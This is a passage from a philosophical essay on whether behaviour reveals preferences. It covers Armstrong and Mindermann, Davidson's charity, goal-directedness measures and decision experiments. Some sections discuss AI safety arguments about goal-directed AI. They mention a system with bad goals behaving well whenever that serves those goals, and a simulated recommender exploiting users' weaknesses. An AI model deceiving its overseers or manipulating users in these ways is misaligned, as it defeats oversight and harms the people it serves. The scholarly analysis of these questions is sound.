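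Suppose that the shortest program for the man's policy is 1,000 lines long. We can turn any compatible pair into a program for the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, which might take 5 more lines. So no compatible pair can be shorter than 995 lines. But we can build any of the three pairs by adding a few lines to the policy's program. For the maximiser, we add a rule that gives 1 to whatever the man does and 0 to everything else, and an instruction to pick the highest number. All three pairs are therefore close to the minimum length.

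A more ordinary explanation is that the man values his health more than the drink but gives too much weight to tonight. We can reverse the sign of everything he values and reverse his planner, so that it treats each reward function as it used to treat the opposite one. The new pair predicts the same behaviour and takes perhaps one more line to describe. So we can't use simplicity to determine even whether he values his health or wants to ruin it.

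These results depend on the programming language. If a language had a one-character command for the ordinary explanation, that explanation would be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which basic steps, such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number, take little code.

They also conjecture, with arguments but no proof, that any explanation most people would find sensible is considerably longer than the three odd ones. A sensible explanation has to include the size of each bias, and our judgements about bias are complicated. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what is rational. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about Allais's gambles in 1974 and got different answers, and some people changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

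Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three odd pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that other contrived pairs would still pass, such as one that describes a man as a maximiser in some situations and as acting from habit in the rest.

### Normative assumptions

People often agree when they judge each other's preferences and lapses in rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*, which include beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational.

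*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives examples of assumptions, such as that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry and that this isn't a good thing, or that moral values matter more than tastes. In the drinker's case, we might assume that what he says at breakfast is better evidence of what he values than what he does at six.

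Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison seems too strong. If preferences are states of mind, then whether the man values his health is a matter of fact, even if his behaviour can't settle it. An assumption linking his behaviour to his preferences could be true or false, like an assumption about how a thermometer works. The assumption is more clearly normative if we use it to decide which of his states of mind should guide his life.

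Gorman and Armstrong also simulate what can happen when a system serves people's irrationalities along with their preferences. Their system recommends videos, with the goal of having users watch to the end. When it has information about both what users enjoy and which tricks work on them, users finish about 77% of its videos, but on average they would have been better off doing something else. With a system that always picks the video they would most enjoy, users finish only about 46% but are left better off. The simulation illustrates why the distinction between irrationality and preference matters, but it can't show how to draw it, because Gorman and Armstrong decided in advance which features of a video appeal to preferences and which are tricks.

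### Charity in interpretation

Decades earlier, Donald Davidson had asked a similar question about how we could understand a stranger whose language we don't know, when we have to work out what he means, believes and wants all at once. His answer, known as the *principle of charity*, was that we have to assume the stranger is mostly consistent, mostly right about his surroundings and mostly drawn to things worth wanting, as far as we can judge. We can still find mistakes and lapses, but only if most of his beliefs and desires make sense.

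In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and asked how those facts determine Karl's beliefs and desires. Lewis required that these beliefs and desires give Karl good reasons for what he does, and that someone with Karl's history could reasonably have them. He later stressed that the first requirement isn't enough, because perverse beliefs and desires can fit a person's behaviour as well as sensible ones do.

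The principle of charity rules out the minimiser, who walks to the bar, catches the barman's eye and pays the right money to get what he values least. It is hard to see what would make it true that he disvalues the drink. The man of habit is also implausible if he finds another bar when his own is shut. But we can make sense of a man who wants to stop drinking and gives in, because most of what he does is reasonable. He goes to work, avoids traffic and hides his drinking from his wife.

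This seems to be a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, since we bring it to the man's behaviour rather than learn it from what he does. But Davidson would deny that it could turn out to be false of people, because in his view having beliefs and desires partly consists in being largely reasonable. If he is right, the minimiser isn't a rival theory that we have failed to refute, because nobody could be like that.

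Even then, charity doesn't settle whether the drinker is irrational, because a man who thinks the evening is worth the bad morning and a man who gives in to temptation are both largely reasonable. Lewis's two requirements also conflict here, so an interpreter has to decide how much weight to give each. If we mainly look for good reasons for what someone does, we will credit him with unusual preferences, as Caplan does with heavy drinkers, but if we mainly try to credit him with sensible desires, we will say that he has ordinary goals and fails to act on them, as Alexander does.

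Interpreters may also differ about what is sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

### Utility over whole histories

A similar argument comes up in AI safety. Some researchers had argued that a very capable AI system would avoid money pumps and other inconsistencies, so it would maximise expected utility and pursue its goals well enough to be dangerous. Rohin Shah objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function can depend on the whole history. One such function gives 1 to whatever the system would do after each history and 0 to anything else. This is the maximiser from the table with histories in place of situations, and it works for the same reason as pairing each option with its menu. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force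 for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches, which maximises a utility function without necessarily trying to achieve anything.

Ronny Fernandez accepts this argument in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, but thinks it is incomplete. Fernandez proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it treats it as maximising expected utility. A robot that only twitches fails this test, because a program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts it as well as a much longer one that models the whole world and works out which action maximises the robot's utility function. A chess program is likely to pass, because the easiest way to predict its next move is usually to ask what would help it win.

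Under this proposal, a utility function built from the drinker's actions explains nothing, because we need to know what he will do before we can write it down. If he orders a beer at six every day and does nothing else relevant, "he orders a beer at six" is a better theory than "he wants alcohol". If he also borrows money when he is short and keeps a bottle at home for when the bars are closed, "he wants alcohol" is the better theory, because it predicts more of his behaviour with fewer assumptions.

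Shah replied that many people find it easiest to predict their laptops by treating them as having goals, and that these people needn't fear their laptops. This objection applies more to inferring danger from Fernandez's definition than to using it to separate goals from habits. The definition is also consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's claims about simplicity. If the man is flexible enough, the shortest program for his "habit" will search for ways to get alcohol, and saying that he has no preferences merely relabels that search. But we still can't tell from the program's length whether he values what he is searching for.

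### What recent methods assume

Programs that infer preferences from behaviour usually assume *Boltzmann rationality*, under which people make mistakes at random and make costly ones less often. With two options,

probability of drinking = e^(βd) / (e^(βd) + 1),

where d is how much more the man values drinking than going home, and β is how reliably he picks what he values more. If he drinks on nine evenings out of ten, then βd is about 2.2. A program that sets β at 1 will conclude that he values drinking 2.2 units more than going home. It would conclude the same about a weak-willed man who valued going home more, because it expects mistakes to be random and his all go the same way.

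*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still finding out what is good for them. If we assume only that a learner has *no regret*, meaning roughly that on average she ends up doing about as well as she could have, we can infer which action she likes best in each situation but, in general, nothing more. We might learn that the man likes drinking best, but not whether he would rather have a lemonade or go home. If we instead assume Boltzmann rationality, we can estimate the whole reward function, with more accuracy for situations the learner visits often. But according to the paper, a perfect Boltzmann chooser has to know exactly how valuable each action is, and people with limited minds don't.

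Other methods try to infer biases and goals together. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) assumes that gathering information is costly and that people weigh the cost against the benefit optimally. It gives a list of inequalities, similar to Afriat's, that hold exactly when someone's actions fit this assumption. They yield a range of possible utility functions and attention costs. If the man never looks at the lemonade on the menu, this method can't count that as a mistake, because it assumes that whatever he overlooked wasn't worth the effort of noticing.

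*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) criticises standard methods for treating people as optimal apart from noise. It aims to estimate how attention biases people's plans, which requires a model of how attention affects planning.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) avoids choosing a model of people's mistakes. It cites a 2022 result by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate that a wrong model of how people choose almost always leads to a wrong reward function. Instead, it trains a program on examples of behaviour labelled with the reward function behind each, and the program then infers the reward functions of new people. This works even if people make systematic mistakes, as long as the new people make them in the same way as those in the examples. But somebody has to supply the labels, so to train the program on drinkers, we would already need to know which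 of them valued drinking.

### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when this helps us predict it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on this idea by measuring how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a particular goal, with the best-fitting β, than by guessing at random. It scores predictions by the average logarithm of the probability they give to what actually happens.

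Suppose the man drinks on 80% of evenings. The best Boltzmann prediction gives drinking a probability of 0.8 and scores −0.50. Random guessing gives it a probability of 0.5 and scores −0.69. His goal-directedness towards drinking is the difference, 0.19. If he always drank, it would be 0.69, the highest possible value for two options.

A man who always went home would also score 0.69 for the goal of drinking, because β may be negative. MacDermott and colleagues intend this, since avoiding something every time is no more likely to be an accident than getting it every time. They mention that one could give such scores a minus sign, but that wouldn't distinguish the maximiser who values drink from the minimiser who disvalues it, since both drink every evening.

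The score also depends on what kinds of goals we consider. If a goal can be about the system's own actions, any completely predictable system gets the highest score, for the reason Shah gave. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by considering goals about the results of actions. For instance, we could measure how well the man's behaviour fits the goal of being drunk by eight. If he orders more when the barman waters the drinks, he will score higher than a man who always orders three.

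A low score may mean that a system lacks ability rather than a goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore first estimates a language model's abilities from its performance on subtasks, then measures how fully it uses them on a larger task. Caplan wanted a similar distinction between being unable to stop drinking and not wanting to. The method assumes that an ability shown in a subtask is still available in the larger task. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) instead compares how likely a policy is under two ways of generating policies, and has to assume in advance which of the two is more goal-directed.

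Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and a tennis player may want to win or to win by a wide margin. Broome raised a similar problem about outcomes. We can sometimes tell these goals apart by changing the situation, for example by swapping the cheese for bread, but there will always be finer distinctions we haven't tested.

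### Looking inside

If behaviour doesn't determine preferences, we might examine the process that produces the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want to win his money, and call because her cards make her think she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and call because his confidence makes her think she will probably lose. Her action is the same in both cases, but we could tell which motive she had by examining the procedure she follows, if we knew which part of it represented her chance of winning.

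*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probes, which read information from a model's internal states. One reason it gives is that a system with bad goals might behave well whenever doing so served those goals. The behavioural tests compare the system's actions with the best possible ones for a given goal, and the probes add evidence about what the system represents while it acts.

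Rajcic and Søgaard are sceptical about this too. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, since many different weights can serve the same goal. But the program was given only the raw weights, and the networks were very simple, so the experiment is weak evidence about probes that examine a large model's states while it runs.

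A brain scan might help to rule out the man of habit if it showed the drinker comparing the evening with the morning after. It would be harder to use against the minimiser, because we would first have to decide which activity in his brain represents valuing something. The natural way to do that is to see which activity usually goes with choosing it, which assumes that people usually choose what they value.

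## Experiments that keep the options the same

A doctor who only watches the drinker can't tell whether he is irrational or just unusual. Experimenters can also ask someone the same question twice within seconds, give people the same facts in a different order, or show them their own choices and ask if they want to change any. These methods remove many of the ordinary reasons for a person's ranking to change, though they don't guarantee that it stays fixed.

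### The same question three times in a row

In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015; final version 2017) asked 80 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, to choose between pairs of gambles. In one pair, the first gamble paid $0.50 or $4.50 with equal chances. The second paid $2.25 with a 50% chance, and $1.60 or $2.80 with a 25% chance each.

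The students first answered ten questions several times each, with other questions in between and no warning about the repeats. Ninety percent gave different answers to at least one question. Later the experimenters told them they would see each question three times in a row, and 71% still changed their answer at least once. Nearly all the changes came in questions where neither gamble was clearly better. On these, students took a median of 7 seconds over the first answer and 2 seconds over each repeat. It takes about 2 seconds just to move a mouse, so they probably weren't thinking the question through again.

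The experimenters paid each student for only one of these choices, picked at random. If the pick is one of the three repeats, a student who answered "first, second, first" has a ⅔ chance of playing the first gamble and a ⅓ chance of playing the second. Suppose the first has an expected utility of 10 and the second 7. The mixture is then worth ⅔ × 10 + ⅓ × 7 = 9, less than the 10 from choosing the first gamble every time. No mixture can be worth more than the better gamble. The students could also sometimes pay 5 cents for the computer to toss a coin between the two gambles, and 29% did so at least once. Someone who maximised expected utility and wanted more money would never pay for the coin, even if the gambles were tied.

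In a questionnaire afterwards, 79% of the students who had changed their answers between consecutive repeats of a question said they did so on purpose, mostly to hedge or to vary the risk. Another 12% said they had changed their minds, and nobody reported a mistake. Hedging makes some sense for a student who isn't sure how much she dislikes risk. Suppose one gamble is worth $3 to her by one standard and $1 by another, while a second gamble is worth $1 by the first standard and $3 by the other. If she judges each gamble by its lower figure, each is worth $1, but a coin toss between them might be worth nearly $2 by both standards.

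Mises could say that the students' valuations changed between answers, though few students described their choices that way. A better defence is that they preferred a mixture of the two gambles to either one alone. If we treat each sequence of three answers as a single option, a transitive ranking can put "first, second, first" at the top. A moderate Humean who requires only transitivity then has no grounds to criticise the students, but one who also accepts expected utility theory still has grounds to do so.

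People who changed their answers on purpose were doing what they preferred, so the experiment is weak evidence that people choose against their preferences. But some of their reasons look weak. One student wrote that "some options were not clearly better, would give each a try". The experimenters revealed no results until the end, so the student couldn't have learned anything by trying both gambles. Hume would call this a mistake about means, and an anti-Humean might add that variety for its own sake is a poor reason to pay for a coin toss.

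The main weakness of the case for deliberate mixing is that it relies on explanations students gave afterwards and on the assumption that tastes don't shift within seconds. Agranov and Ortoleva grant that their data can't rule out such shifts. They repeated the experiment with a single question and stakes ten times higher, and 13 of 26 students at the California Institute of Technology still changed their answers. So did 34% of another group choosing between payments at different dates, and 42% of a third group dividing money with strangers. But Adeney later ran an experiment designed to separate the explanations of mixing, and attributes most of it to randomness in people's choices and only a little to a settled liking for mixtures.

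### The same restaurants in another order

Russo, Carlson and Meloy (2006), in *Choosing an Inferior Alternative*, tried to make people choose something they had earlier ranked lower. They asked participants to compare restaurants on features such as atmosphere, opening hours and parking. The procedure had three steps:

1. The participant chose between restaurants A and B. Suppose she chose A.
2. She compared B with a third restaurant, C, and then altered C's features until it was exactly as attractive to her as B.
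3. Two weeks later, she chose between A and the altered C. This time the experimenters began with the information that favoured C.

The third step exploits what Marginal Revolution's *Choosing an Inferior Alternative* (2007) describes as confirmation bias before the decision. Once an option is ahead, people interpret new information in its favour. If they see a restaurant's best features first, it can therefore stay ahead even if it is the worse option.

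Sixty-two percent of participants chose the altered C, compared with 41% of the control group, whose information the experimenters hadn't arranged to favour either restaurant. The order of information therefore accounts for a difference of 21 percentage points. Russo, Carlson and Meloy note that 41% is below chance, as it should be. *Choosing an Inferior Alternative*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that we should compare the 41% with zero, because these people apparently reversed their own preference in two weeks without anybody trying to manipulate them.

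But nobody in the control group had chosen between A and the altered C before. The experimenters inferred that each participant preferred A to C because she preferred A to B and had made C equal to B. This inference depends on her preferences being transitive and on her having matched B and C accurately. If she made C slightly too attractive, she may have preferred it to A all along. A reader of the post also pointed out that people's taste in restaurants depends on their mood. These are serious weaknesses, but they should affect both groups equally, so they can't easily explain the 21-point difference.

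An economist who defines preference by choice will say that the order of information changed what some participants preferred. A moderate Humean can reply that these participants' choices conflict, provided their tastes stayed the same for two weeks. The case is promising for anyone who thinks people choose against their preferences, because these participants chose a restaurant they had placed lower in their earlier answers.

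According to the abstract of *Choosing an inferior alternative* (2006), participants had no valid awareness of the distortion and were just as confident when they chose the inferior restaurant. They judged it better at the time and acted on that judgement, so their choice wasn't weakness of will. If they had misread the facts about parking or atmosphere, Hume would allow us to criticise their beliefs. An anti-Humean has nothing to add, because there is nothing wrong with wanting either restaurant.

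### Health plans that always cost more

Few people want to pay more for the same insurance. Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2015), in *Do Individuals Make Sensible Health Insurance Decisions*, studied a large American company whose employees could choose among plans that differed only in price and in how they split medical bills between employee and insurer. The final version, published in 2017, covers 23,894 employees.

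Many of the plans were *dominated*, meaning that another plan left the employee better off financially however much care she used. For example, suppose two plans differ only in these figures:

| | Yearly premium | Deductible (what she pays before the insurer contributes) |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Plan 2 | $1,600 | $500 |

Plan 2 can save her at most $500 in medical bills, but it costs $600 more. She will be at least $100 worse off with it whether she stays healthy or spends a month in hospital, so plan 2 isn't the better choice however cautious she is about money.

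Most employees chose dominated plans, and the extra cost came to about 24% of their premiums. Bhargava (2015) reports that in follow-up experiments with hypothetical choices, most people still picked a dominated plan from a menu of four that differed only in deductible and price, so the length of the menu wasn't the only cause. They seemed to choose by considering their health and risk tolerance, without comparing what the plans would cost. Bhargava and colleagues attribute these choices to a severe lack of understanding of health insurance.

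Liu and Sydnor mention a 2013 study by Benjamin Handel that found employees elsewhere also routinely enrolled in dominated plans. *Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance* (2024) uses records and a survey from a large public university to investigate how such choices relate to another costly choice, forgoing an employer's pension contributions.

Someone who thinks that behaviour always satisfies preference can say that the employees disliked deductibles enough to pay to avoid them. That means re-describing the outcomes so that paying a doctor $500 is worse than paying $600 in premiums, which may be true for some people. An employee with no savings might sensibly pay $100 more over the year to avoid a $1,000 bill in January. This possibility is the chief weakness of the evidence from the company, because the data record what people chose but not why.

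The follow-up experiments make it unlikely that most employees had such a reason. If they didn't understand what a deductible would cost them, they resemble Romeo, who acted on a false belief. A moderate Humean can say that they chose a poor means to an end they already had. They weren't acting against their own judgement, because they had never judged the cheaper plan to be better. An anti-Humean would be interested only in an employee who understood the figures, had plenty of savings and still wanted plan 2. Like Parfit's man with his operation, she would be accepting a loss for almost nothing.

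How easily people can see that one option dominates another seems to matter a great deal. When Agranov and Ortoleva asked students three times in a row to choose between 98 tokens for sure and 103 tokens for sure, every student chose the 103 every time.

### Gilboa's criterion

If the employees misunderstood their plans, we might expect them to choose differently once somebody explained the figures. Gilboa, whose idea Ahmed borrowed for his definition of rational choice, proposed this as the test of irrationality in 2010. By his test, a choice is irrational for a person if she would want to change it after seeing an analysis of it, and rational for her if she understands the analysis and keeps her choice.

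The criterion appeals to people who don't want to impose their own standards, because it lets the chooser judge whether the choice was rational. It also seems to fit the puzzle about the drinker, since explaining something to him needn't change his options or what he cares about. The psychologist Jonathan Baron objects to basing standards on this kind of evidence. He thinks philosophical argument alone should settle what is rational, because standards drawn from what people do can't be used to judge what they do.

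Allais had a similar idea long before Gilboa. Mongin (2017) describes Allais's "experimental definition of rationality", on which the experiment itself would show whether people were rational. In the 1970s a few researchers inspired by Allais asked people for the reasons behind their choices and drew conclusions about rationality from their answers. Mongin wants decision theorists to revive the method.

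### Arguing with people about Allais's gambles

In 1974, Slovic and Tversky tested whether people would change their choices after reading an argument against those choices. They gave 29 people a version of Allais's gambles. Those who violated the sure-thing principle then read a defence of it, and those who obeyed it read Allais's case for violating it. When everyone chose again, violating the principle was still the most common pattern. But the sample was small, and nobody received any money.

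Economists at the University of Osnabrück have since repeated the experiment online with 147 people, who could win real money:

| First choices | People | Argument they read | How many changed sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed the principle | 87 | Allais's | 33 |
| Violated it | 60 | Savage's | 32 |

The number of people who obeyed the principle barely changed, from 87 before reading the arguments to 86 afterwards, but the violations shifted towards Allais's pattern. At first, about as many people violated the principle in the opposite direction as in Allais's. Afterwards, 50 chose as Allais had suggested and only 11 did the reverse. Nobody had defended the reverse pattern, and many of the people who started with it gave it up.

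Savage's argument changed the choices of 53% of its readers, and Allais's changed those of 38%. Participants' wish to please the experimenters may explain some of these changes, but if it explained all of them, the two arguments should have been equally effective.

Mises would say that each participant chose what he preferred both before and after reading. A moderate Humean can say with some confidence that the reverse pattern is a mistake, but has to decide how to classify the 17 people who chose as Allais suggested both times. They may have cared about disappointment, in which case a fuller description of the outcomes would make their choices consistent. Or they may not have understood the argument. This second possibility is awkward for Gilboa, because unless we check that people understood the explanation, his criterion could count someone as rational just because he did not understand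 it.

The 33 people who changed sides after reading Allais are also a problem for the criterion. Their original choices obeyed expected utility theory, but the criterion seems to class those choices as irrational because an argument made people want to change them. It also classes the original choices of the 32 who changed in the other direction as irrational. Gilboa could accept both results, because the criterion is relative to the person. But if a person would switch again after hearing a reply, the criterion gives no stable classification of her choices.

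### Choosing a rule before seeing the gambles

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, let people say which rules they wanted to follow before they chose anything. The main experiment had 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, and three stages:

1. Participants saw rules as diagrams with coloured circles standing for unknown gambles. For each rule, they decided whether to let it choose for them. Someone who accepted transitivity, and who then chose A over B and B over C, would automatically get A when the alternative was C.
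2. They chose among real gambles that Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected because people often violate the rules when choosing among them.
3. They saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their own choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

About 85% of participants accepted any given one of the six standard axioms. To check that people weren't accepting whatever they saw, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that gives you C rather than A after you have chosen A over B and B over C. Only about 10% accepted these.

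Accepting an axiom didn't help people obey it. For example, 90% accepted *stochastic dominance*, the rule that people should take a gamble if it offers a better chance of exceeding every amount, but 85% of those who accepted it then violated it. Hardly anyone violated it in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, where dominance was obvious. Similarly, 85% accepted a rule that they should always give the same answer to the same question, but 46% of those people broke it. Most of Agranov and Ortoleva's students deliberately broke the same rule.

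When participants saw the conflicts, they changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of cases, dropped the axiom in 13%, and left the conflict in place in 37%. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the choices that participants changed to fit the axiom as mistakes by the participants' own standards.

The 37% are the closest these experiments come to weakness of will. The participants still said they wanted their choices to follow the rule, could see on the screen that a choice broke it, and kept the choice. But they may have wanted to follow the rule only most of the time, or may not have understood the conflict. Unlike the drinker, they also had no obvious temptation to resist.

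### A reanalysis and a replication

For each of the six standard axioms, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, compared how often people changed their choices to fit the axiom with how often they changed them to fit its opposite. If people merely want to match whatever rule they have accepted, the two rates should be similar.

The rates differed clearly for only two axioms, transitivity and the principle that removing other options shouldn't change a choice. They did not differ clearly for independence, a close relative of the sure-thing principle. Nielsen and Rehbeck's own online experiment had already found a similar result. In 31% of cases, participants changed their gambles to fit the rule they had accepted, whether that rule was independence or its opposite.

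Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment with 451 Americans on the principle about removing options, which confirmed the original findings with smaller effects. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise violations of more complicated axioms even when somebody points them out. But the individual comparisons in the reanalysis are weak evidence because so few people accepted an opposite rule and then broke it, so failing to find a difference for independence doesn't show that there isn't one.

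### Why the two designs seem to disagree

Slovic and Tversky's result suggests that people stand by their violations, while Nielsen and Rehbeck's suggests that people regard them as mistakes. Slovic and Tversky's subjects read an argument about particular gambles after choosing, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck's committed themselves to a rule in the abstract and then discovered that they had broken it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts the two designs and counts only a handful of such experiments since Gilboa's proposal.

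Part of the disagreement comes from averaging over six axioms. For independence alone, 34% of the participants who had accepted the axiom and broken it changed their gambles to fit it, and 16% dropped the axiom. These figures are much less favourable to the axiom than those for all six combined.

Another part of the difference comes from who heard an argument. In Osnabrück, 53% of the people who had violated the sure-thing principle switched to obeying it, so they were almost as willing to switch as Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants. The total number of violations stayed the same because the experimenters also argued with people who had obeyed the principle, and a similar number of them switched to violating it. Nielsen and Rehbeck gave nobody an argument for violating an axiom. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Many people who violate independence, and many who obey it,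 will switch if they hear only the argument for the other side.

### Whether explaining creates the preference

An explanation may reveal a preference someone already had, or it may give her a new one. If a colleague tells an employee that plan 2 will cost her at least $100 more, she learns a fact that matters to her because she already wants to keep her money. We can be fairly confident that she preferred the cheaper plan all along. If someone tells her that payments common to two gambles shouldn't affect her choice between them, she may be hearing a principle she had never held. When she changes her choice, the explanation may have given her a new preference.

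After reversing one of his Allais choices, Savage wrote that he had corrected an error, although he granted that in an important sense preferences can't be in error. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, by Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, examines his reasoning alongside behavioural economists' claims to find the hidden preferences of people who violate the usual axioms. Savage's change of mind is good evidence of what he wanted after thinking about it, but much weaker evidence of what he had wanted before, since, as Infante and colleagues noted, he could have become consistent in other ways.

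Nielsen and Rehbeck's design reduces the worry, since participants accept the rules before they see any gambles and nobody argues for the rules. But the experiment still asks people to consider general rules they may never have thought about, and then shows them their inconsistencies. The results for independence and its opposite suggest that some of them change their choices only to match what they said earlier. Researchers could test this further by bringing participants back some weeks later with new gambles and no reminder of the rules. If participants violated the axiom again, that would suggest that the explanation had influenced them only briefly, though they might also have failed to notice the new violation.

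Parfit's man already knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, so he would fully agree with an explanation that revealed exactly what he wants and still book the operation. His choice is therefore rational for him by Gilboa's criterion, which an anti-Humean will take as a reason to reject the criterion.
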